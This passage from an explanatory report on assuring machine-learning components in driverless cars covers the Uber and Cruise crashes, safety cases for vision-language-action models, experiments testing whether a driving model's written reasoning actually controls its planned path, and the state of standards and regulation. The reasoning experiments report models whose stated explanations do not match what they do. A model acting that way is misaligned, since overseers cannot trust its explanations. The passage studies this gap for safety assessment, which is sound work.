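| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

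The perception system failed because it never classified her as a pedestrian and kept changing how it classified her. But it detected her early and tracked her until the crash, so it would have passed a test that checked only for detection.

The worst fault lay in the link between perception and deliberation. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the typical goal for its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, it ignored the past positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was nearly 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop, even with the gradual build-up of braking its design prescribed. A correct prediction at that point could still have prevented the crash.

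Deliberation made things worse. The car planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had designed the system to wait one second before any emergency braking. After that wait, the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, and in that case the design called only for a gradual slowdown and an alarm. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at under 20 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up.

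The planner might have passed a test that used correct context models, since the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk if the label stayed the same. A separate test of perception would have revealed the unstable labels, but the testers could not have known how dangerous those labels were without reading the rule about past positions. Separate checks could have caught the fault only if someone had compared perception's output with the input that prediction required.

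Because the car's software was divided into parts, investigators could read its labels and predictions after the crash, and Uber could make specific repairs. The updated software kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and braked to reduce the impact when it could not prevent a crash.

Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, might have saved the woman even without these repairs. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, the system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

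### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

The published evidence about the Cruise crash comes from investigations the company commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's response. Smith (2024), on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two reports, although Exponent's is partly redacted, and reached harsher conclusions about the car.

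A woman was crossing against the signal as the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan beside it pulled away from a traffic light. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The car stopped, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

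The first faults were in deliberation, while perception was working. The car had tracked the woman for half a minute, but it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane because a learned component predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with the California rule on due care. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the car's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other.

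Perception failed after the Nissan struck her. The autonomous car lost track of her two seconds before it hit her too, and recognised her only intermittently after that. When she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead, it could still have avoided her by braking immediately, but it did not send a braking command for another half second.

The decision to pull over came from a fault in the link between perception and deliberation. The car's collision detection used the last object positions from perception to work out where the car had been hit. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its laser scanners could hardly detect her, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a side impact with nobody underneath the car, so the planner's decision was reasonable given its false context model. An error about the car's own position on the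 map also contributed.

Exponent reported that no sensor, computer or program had malfunctioned. The missing requirement was that, after hitting something unidentified, the car should stay put until a person had checked. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. Cruise's engineers had apparently not planned for this, and some staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic". But a car could follow the missing rule without tracking the pedestrian. NHTSA records that Cruise later recalled its collision detection software, which could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

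In both crashes, one part's response would have been acceptable if its input had been right. Engineers who favour separate checking can conclude that they need to specify the links between parts as carefully as the parts themselves. Those who favour a single learned model can reply that people wrote the faulty links, and that a system without them has no labels to confuse or collision category to get wrong.

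### When perception and deliberation share one model

A vision-language-action model takes images and text and produces actions, usually as a path for the next few seconds. It has no separate detector for a method such as AMLAS to assess. Many of these models also describe the scene in a sentence or more before planning the path, such as "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". This text resembles a context model, and developers often present it as an explanation.

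Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose RAISE, a method for building safety cases for such systems. They apply it to SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera and can follow a passenger's instructions. Their main concern is that passengers may ask for something dangerous, such as reversing towards a person.

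RAISE begins with a hazard analysis of nine situations, including junctions, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. Conventional hazard analysis lists only what can go wrong. Yu and colleagues add "safe events", which describe what should happen when an instruction is harmless, because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. They then use two reusable templates to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones in each situation. These arguments, together with claims about SimLingo's other functions, support the top claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the simulator.

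This argument addresses a hazard that older safety cases ignored, and it can be used to assess the car's behaviour without separating perception from deliberation. However, the claim about rejecting instructions still depends on perception, because whether an instruction is safe depends on the scene. Reversing, for example, is safe if nobody is behind the car. RAISE covers perception with the claim that SimLingo processes camera information "properly", which sets no limit on errors and does not specify the distance at which the car must recognise a person.

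Yu and colleagues report no test results showing how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions, accepts safe ones or misses pedestrians. The safety case for SMIRK did include detailed results. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicting sensor information and uncertainty to future work, and want to apply RAISE to other models.

SimLingo scored below chance on an independent test of scene understanding. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 driving models and 3 general vision-language models on 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affect the car. For example, a pedestrian waiting beside a crosswalk may not affect the car yet but could do so by stepping out, while a parked van may be irrelevant. SimLingo answered 34 per cent correctly, whereas guessing would achieve about 46 per cent. Answers in the wrong format counted as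 errors, and the questions used photographs of real streets, which SimLingo does not normally drive on. The result therefore doesn't show how well SimLingo drives in CARLA, but it also doesn't support the claim that the model understands the scene well enough to judge instructions.

### Whether the stated reason determines the action

If a model's text controlled its path, engineers could check the text much as they would check a context model. Several recent experiments have tested whether the text does control the path.

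*More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) describes driving models trained on a large set of questions and written reasoning. Training without the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, but leaving out information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. The researchers suggest that the reasoning is a by-product and does not cause the plan. But a model trained without written reasoning is a different model, so this comparison can't show whether a finished model uses the text it writes.

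Chembu and colleagues compared how well their 13 models answered questions with how closely their planned paths matched those of human drivers. The correlation between accuracy and path error was −0.1. UniDrive-VLA, the model with the most accurate paths, ranked seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Even a true correlation of zero would show only that models that explain well do not always drive well, and a model could still act on its own bad explanations.

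Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning of a few models with contradictory versions. The path planned by NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 did not change, but they tried this on only one scene.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) carried out the most direct test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images the same, edited the text each of four models had written, and had the model plan its path again. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", or replaced a decision to stop with one to continue. They also tried deleting all the text.

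A model might react to any change of wording, so Manalu and colleagues also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. They measured the effect of an edit as

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original),

where D is the average distance between corresponding points on two planned paths. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table gives the results in metres.

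| Model and test set | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their text than to having its meaning reversed. Alpamayo-1.5 planned almost the same path without text, but text with the wrong meaning moved its path by up to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. The percentage understates the effect, because the end of the path moved by about 2 metres, more than half the width of many traffic lanes. But the measurement doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction the edited text described.

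Manalu and colleagues then checked whether unedited paths matched the models' stated directions. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, which is close to chance. Alpamayo's poor result may be partly due to the method, which checked only whether the path ended to the left or right of its start, so a car that nudged right on a road bending left could still be counted as going left.

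AutoVLA's text usually agreed with its path, although negating the text hardly affected the path. The two probably agree because both follow from the same images and route instructions. An engineer could use such text to warn of what the car will do, since a car that outputs "turn left" will probably turn left. But proving that the text is always sensible would not prove that the path is, because the path depends little on the text.

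In a further test, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had named as its reason. The models stopped mentioning the object, which suggests that their text responds to the images, but their paths did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give no count of such mismatches.

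These experiments used research models and recorded scenes, in which the planned path never affects what happens next. They still show that engineers can't assume a model's text is a working link between perception and deliberation, and have to test this for each model. None of the four models that Manalu and colleagues examined gave consistently good results.

### An explicit context model or end-to-end learning

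*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Foundation Model Assurance Stack" that keeps the link between perception and deliberation explicit. A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, may help to recognise objects, build the context model or suggest plans, but it may not control the car directly. Conventional software reasons about the context model, and a guard can hand control to a simpler, verified controller.

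Their most useful idea for separate checking is a contract at each link. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", perception would have to provide the evidence for the label, how uncertain it is, how long it remains valid and the conditions under which it is reliable. If perception couldn't meet the contract, it would have to report "unknown". In Tempe, such a contract could have required the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. In San Francisco, it could have required the car to treat the woman it had lost track of as still nearby.

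A contract can't close the specification gap, because people still have to decide when "pedestrian" is the right label. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that information may be lost at every link, from the sensors to the context model and from the decision to the brakes. Their paper proposes a research agenda and does not report a car built this way.

This loss of information is the strongest argument for end-to-end learning, in which developers train one model on the whole task, from sensor data to driving. The Uber car's sensors recorded an object moving steadily across the road, but the software discarded this movement because of a human-written rule. A model trained end to end can learn to use whatever in the images helps it drive, including details that nobody has a word for. Yu and colleagues add that vision-language-action models drive flexibly and do well in simulator competitions.

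End-to-end training does not ensure that a model learns the right details, though. Chembu and colleagues found that driving models answered 2 to 34 percentage points fewer questions correctly than the general models they were built from. The researchers blame rewards that tied the models' reasoning to familiar driving paths. An end-to-end model could also contain a fault like Uber's without producing any labels or predictions for investigators to read.

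The two sides disagree about whether an explicit context model makes a car safer and its failures easier to predict. An experiment could test both claims, but nobody seems to have run one. Two teams would build cars with the same sensors and driving data, one with an explicit context model and the other with a single end-to-end model. With the same testing budget for each car, assessors would check the first car's parts and the links between them, but test the second only as a whole. They would then predict how often each car would crash in new simulated scenarios chosen by outsiders, including versions of the Tempe and San Francisco crashes.

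If the first car crashed no more often than the second, end-to-end car and the assessors predicted its crashes better, the result would favour an explicit context model. If the second car crashed less and its crashes were just as predictable, there would be little reason to keep the parts separate. Regulators would face a harder choice if the second car were safer but less predictable. The test would need about 4,700 scenarios per car to reliably distinguish a crash rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent.

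The assessors should also edit the first car's context model, as Manalu and colleagues edited text. If they replace a person at the kerb with a lamp post and the car still slows down just as much, its planner is relying on something other than the context model, and checks of that model are less useful than they seem. Collisions would be easy to count in all these tests, but people would have to judge whether either car had driven considerately, since no written rule fully defines considerate driving.

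## Why standards bodies and regulators have not settled on one method

Putzer and Wozniak wrote in February 2020 that there was no generally accepted approach. At the time, ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, did not explain how to use AI safely. Standards bodies have since published several documents on AI in vehicles, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules for driverless cars. As of December 2026, Putzer and Wozniak's claim is partly out of date, because road regulators now largely agree on the form of the argument that a maker has to present. But there is still no general agreement on how good the car's learned components must be or how a maker can show it.

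A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that helps makers show that a product meets requirements. It is binding only if a law or contract refers to it. Regulations are binding, and certification is an independent body's decision that a product complies with them. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, and note that many existing standards are not used by any regulator. Engineers may therefore value a method that has no role in deciding whether a car is allowed on the road.

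### Standards written for programmed software

Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how likely a person is to prevent the harm. These grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. In a driverless car, failing to brake for a pedestrian at 50 km/h would probably get a D, since nobody is at the wheel to step in.

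The level determines how rigorously the developers must work. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 software methods in the standard, including coding rules, inspections and ways to choose test cases. The principle is that rigorous development makes the risk from software faults acceptably low, so the developers don't have to measure the software's error rate.

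Tracing code back to requirements and hazards works well for a program that calculates stopping distances. An engineer writes the formula, a programmer turns it into code, and a reviewer compares the two. If the car brakes too late, the team can trace the fault from the code to the requirement and then to the hazard. A pedestrian detector has neither a complete requirement nor readable code. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set can't replace the requirement, because it covers only its own examples, while a requirement can cover an unlimited number of inputs. Training doesn't count as verification either, since it fits the network to those same examples.

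### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the standard's verification and testing methods survive these two problems. For each ASIL, they calculated

score = total weight of the usable methods / total weight of all the methods.

A method has a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it at that level and 1 if it recommends it. If there were two methods of each weight and one of each remained usable, the usable methods would have a weight of 3 out of a total of 6, for a score of 0.5. The scores were then averaged over the four levels.

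If a component has no specification but engineers can interpret how it works, it scores 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. If it has a full specification but nobody can interpret it, it still scores 0.97 for testing but only 0.26 for verification. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, so it can score at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These scores count methods and do not show how many faults each method would catch.

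*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), an earlier review by Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki, concludes that about 40 per cent of the standard's methods for software units do not apply to machine learning at all. Putzer and Wozniak draw on this review for a more optimistic statement, that most of the 34 methods could apply and seven need adaptation. Their wording seems to come from *Automotive safety and machine learning* (2018), by Henriksson, Borg and Englund, which considered the 27 methods that the standard highly recommends for ASIL D and found the seven among those.

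The seven methods are semi-formal notations, inspection, semi-formal verification, static code analysis, back-to-back comparison tests and two measures of how thoroughly tests cover the code. Henriksson and colleagues asked two safety experts how to adapt them. The experts thought existing tools were adequate for static analysis and the two coverage measures. For notations, inspection and semi-formal verification, they wanted engineers to examine the network's training and design instead of the finished network.

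A method may apply to a neural network and still reveal very little. Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches that the tests have run. If a braking program has a separate branch for wet roads, low coverage can show that nobody tested it. A typical image network performs much the same calculations on every image, so a single photograph of an empty street could give almost full coverage. Henriksson and colleagues call full branch coverage irrelevant for a network and recommend testing how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input.

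Salay and Czarnecki propose to adapt the standard, beginning with a rule that developers may use machine learning only for requirements they cannot specify completely. Conventional software with radar or a laser scanner would handle "detect obstacles within 10 metres", and a network could handle "detect pedestrians within 10 metres". Developers would still write the strongest partial specification they can for the network. For example, an object at least 8 feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, and moving a person sideways within an image should not change the network's output. Engineers can check the network against such rules on new images, and the car can check some of them while driving.

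These rules would catch some mistakes, but a network could satisfy both and still fail to detect a woman under an umbrella. The proposal also assumes that each network is one component in a conventionally designed system, so it does not cover a vision-language-action model that turns images directly into a path.

### Closed environments and unwritten arguments

Putzer and Wozniak also complained that the older standards implicitly assume a closed environment. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain what this means for mobile robots and other machinery. A traditional safeguard might be a light barrier that shuts a machine down when someone crosses the beam. Engineers can foresee most of what happens in a fenced-off factory cell. A robot in an open yard may have to steer around cyclists and many other moving objects,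 and its evasive manoeuvre may be wrong for a kind of object that nobody considered.

A robot that stopped whenever anything came near would seldom get its work done, so designers want safeguards that respond to the situation, such as slowing a robot arm only when a person is close. These safeguards need good perception. That often requires machine learning, which the European safety standards for machinery did not provide for.

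Adler and Klaes also explain why an auditor can't fix the problem by applying the old standards more strictly. A standards committee has reasons to think that the activities it prescribes will make a product safe, but those reasons are unwritten and depend on the kind of product the committee had in mind. The auditor checks that the maker has carried out the activities. If the committee assumed that safety functions would be simple, a complex robot can pass every check without anyone asking whether the reasons still hold. In an assurance case, the maker has to state those reasons.

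SAE International's gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains how and why existing standards can't be reliably used for AI in aircraft. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) notes that aviation is nevertheless adopting machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as perception in poor visibility.

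### What the current frameworks require

None of the main frameworks sets a common numerical pass mark for learned components.

| Framework and status | What it covers | Main evidence | Pass mark for learned components | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, second edition 2018 | Malfunctions of electronics and software in road vehicles | Records of prescribed activities, test results, safety case | None; its failure-rate targets are for random hardware faults | Nobody directly, though carmakers often require it of suppliers |
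| ISO 21448, published 2022 | Vehicle functions that work as built but are inadequate, and foreseeable misuse | Hazard analysis, tests of known and unknown dangerous situations | None; makers set their own acceptance criteria | Nobody directly |
| ISO/PAS 8800, published 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Requirements, data and test records, assurance argument | None | Nobody directly |
| UL 4600, first published 2020 | Fully automated vehicles | Safety case with independent assessment | None | Nobody directly |
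| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance, extended 2024 | Machine learning in aviation, where it assists or works with people | Safety, security and ethics assessments, evidence about data and training | None | Nobody directly; it guides applicants for approval |
| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, draft of 2025 | Aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning | Records of development and assurance | No common figure; it is a process standard | Nobody, unless a regulator accepts or requires it |
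| UN rules on automated driving, adopted June 2026 | Cars, buses and goods vehicles that drive themselves | Audited safety management, several kinds of test, safety case, monitoring in use | None | Makers in countries that apply the rules |
| EU AI Act, in force with high-risk duties postponed | AI systems, graded by risk | Risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight | None; accuracy must be "appropriate" | Providers and users of AI in the EU; cars and aircraft mainly through their own laws |

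ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to filling the gap that Putzer and Wozniak found in ISO 26262, but CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, points out that the document does not define how an AI system should reach an ASIL. Suppose a carmaker orders an ASIL D pedestrian detector from a supplier. The supplier can follow ISO/PAS 8800 for its data, training and tests, but the two companies still have to negotiate what makes the detector good enough for ASIL D.

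UL 4600 came out two months after Putzer and Wozniak made their claim. Chance and colleagues describe it as a guide to developing safety cases for fully automated vehicles. Makers are largely free to choose their evidence, so two compliant safety cases may have little in common.

Aviation has moved more slowly. According to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aviation standards, their joint committee began work in 2019 and published its statement of concerns in 2021 and its taxonomy in December 2024. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments on the draft standard until mid-September 2025. The committee's slides gave June 2026 as the publication target, while EUROCAE's list of planned documents gave the end of 2026.

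EASA's guidance first covered AI that assists people, such as software that advises a pilot. In 2024, EASA extended it to AI that works in a team with people, but not to AI that acts without human oversight. An aircraft maker that wants to use a learned system to fly without a pilot therefore has less guidance than the table may suggest.

The AI Act was still a proposal when Adler and Klaes compared it with their own ideas. It has since become law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postpones them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The supporting European standards were not ready when the EU agreed to the delay, so makers faced a future legal duty with no agreed technical way to show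 that they met it.

### What the United Nations rules settle

The UN rules are the biggest change since 2020. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June. The rules have two parallel texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, such as the United States, let makers certify their own. The first is a UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes the second.

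Both texts require a maker to have a safety management system that covers the automated driving system's whole life. Auditors must examine that management system, according to UN News (2026). The maker must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulation tools are credible. It must also present a safety case showing that the vehicle can perform the entire driving task safely, and monitor and report on the vehicle's performance after release.

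For the car at the pedestrian crossing, auditors would examine how the company finds and corrects hazards. The engineers might simulate thousands of crossings, repeat some on a track with a dummy, and show that the simulated and real cars brake at the same point. They would then use these results in the safety case to support the claim about pedestrians. If cars on the road later braked too late in rain, the company would have to investigate whether the safety case was wrong. The rules therefore combine a controlled process, tests of behaviour and a record in service.

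The rules don't specify how good the pedestrian detector has to be. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the representative of Japan, who co-chaired the group that drafted them, explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria.

Assessors face difficult decisions when makers claim the same failure rate for different designs. Suppose one maker's detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, but a separate radar brake responds to 99 in 100 of those it misses. A second maker has no radar brake, but its detector misses only one pedestrian in 100,000. If these figures are right, both cars fail to respond to one pedestrian in 100,000. The first maker has to show that the brake still works in scenes where the detector fails, while the second has to support a much more ambitious claim about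 a neural network. One assessor might accept both arguments, and another might reject either.

A draft guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs gives explanations and examples, including some on safety cases, but introduces no new obligations. Differences between assessors matter because countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation generally accept each other's approvals, so cars approved by a lenient authority could end up on roads in other countries. UN News reports the hope that the rules will prevent "fragmented national approaches", but common wording alone can't prevent them if authorities interpret "unreasonable risk" differently.

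A follow-up group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 to discuss issues that remain unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these include the provisions on safety cases, how to assess a car against a "competent and careful" driver, and end-to-end systems, which may have no separate detector to assess.

### Why there is no common pass mark

One explanation is that industries tolerate different amounts of risk, which affects the methods they can use. A warehouse might accept a robot that drops one parcel in 100, and about 300 deliveries without a drop would support the claim that the robot meets that limit. Testing alone can't show that an aircraft system meets aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

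This explains why aviation and warehouse robotics use different methods, but not why engineers working on the same kind of driverless car disagree about whether to rely on guards, tests of the detector or knowledge of how the system decides.

Technology changes faster than standards, which partly explains the lack of an agreed method, but the basic problem is much older. The aviation committee will have spent about seven years on its machine-learning standard if it meets its targets, and in that time carmakers have gone from separate detectors to experiments with models that perform the whole driving task. However, Putzer and Wozniak cite a 1996 proposal to certify the process of training a neural network, which included questions that a future standard should answer. The thirty years since then would have been enough to write one if engineers had agreed on the answers.

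Adler and Klaes give a more convincing explanation. They consider adding a table of measures for AI to the older standards. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more of these measures developers would have to apply. Makers would expect the AI measures to be as effective as the existing ones for programmed software at the same level of danger. But the existing standards give no figures for how effective any software measure is. Nobody knows how much a code inspection lowers the risk of a fatal fault, so nobody can work out how much checking of training data would lower it by the same amount.

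A committee could set a target for the network's error rate instead. The general standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that acts only when needed, SIL 4, the strictest, means a failure probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ each time it is needed. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of typical learned classifiers between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, even after developers have applied many of the usual precautions. Those rates range from ten times the upper limit of SIL 4 to 10,000 times the lower limit.

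The comparison is only approximate, because a classifier's error rate is usually per image, whereas a car has many images of each pedestrian and one mistake among them may do no harm. SIL 4 is also an extreme case. The lowest level, SIL 1, allows up to one failure in ten, which many classifiers could meet. A committee could therefore set a numerical pass mark for functions with modest safety requirements, but for the most dangerous ones it would have to choose either a figure that no current network could meet alone or one that might alarm the public.

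Because makers keep evidence proprietary, it is harder to learn which development activities reduce failures. Researchers could estimate this if makers published how they had developed many different detectors and how often each one failed on the road. For now, researchers have SMIRK's simulator project and Waymo's crash data, but no published project that follows the German guide VDE-AR-E 2842-61.

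Greater openness would help only if the projects were comparable. One detector may fail less often than another because it has better training data, an easier operating domain or a better camera, and researchers would need many projects to separate these causes. The monitoring that the UN rules require could supply some of this information if authorities share it with the people who write standards.

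### The case against a single method

Some engineers would reply that the frameworks already have enough in common. UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800, the UN rules and the York method for learned components all involve a structured argument with evidence. The idea has also spread beyond road vehicles. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes assurance cases for the US Department of Defense. Developers would have to support the claim that a system achieves its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk when operating within its defined scope. They would have to assess risks but could choose the technique.

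Kapusta and colleagues want a common argument because separate reviews can miss dangers that fall between them. For example, a safety board may find that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, and a security team may find no weakness in its software. But neither may have considered that an attacker could put a pattern on a wall that makes the robot misclassify what it sees and drive dangerously. If both teams have to support the same top claim, a reviewer is more likely to notice that nobody covered the attack.

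An assurance case can also carry evidence from one company to the next. Adler and Klaes describe a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. If it uses an infrared camera, its supplier can guarantee correct reports only if the camera can detect the worker's body heat. The robot's maker can't ensure this, because thick clothing might block the heat, so it passes the condition on to the warehouse, which can restrict what its workers wear. A rule that every worker detector must pass the same laboratory test could miss this condition.

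In *Assured Autonomy*, a report from a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) give a more general argument against a single method. They hold that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and that assurance will look different for different stakeholders because each application has its own risks and trade-offs. By this reasoning, regulators should not expect a method that works for warehouse robots to work for aircraft.

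A compulsory method could also do harm if the committee chose badly. Engineers still disagree about how to assure learned perception, and a law that required one method could stop manufacturers from adopting a better one later. It might even direct effort away from safety. For example, if a regulator required 95 per cent accuracy on a fixed set of images, companies would have a reason to improve their score on those images even if doing so didn't make their cars less likely to hit anyone.

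These are persuasive arguments against requiring the same evidence everywhere, but agreeing to use assurance cases doesn't settle what evidence they should contain. If one maker's case depends on a simple guard and another's on tests of the detector, a regulator needs some way to compare them.

Industries could make that comparison easier by agreeing on how to measure performance while keeping their own limits. Topcu and colleagues call for new benchmarks and testbeds, and say the lack of clear requirements that engineers can act on is a significant bottleneck. Makers of cars and hospital robots could, for example, both report how many people their detectors miss per encounter, with separate figures for good and poor light and an uncertainty range for each. Using the same measure, a hospital could then accept a higher miss rate for a slow, lightweight robot than a road regulator accepts for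 a car.
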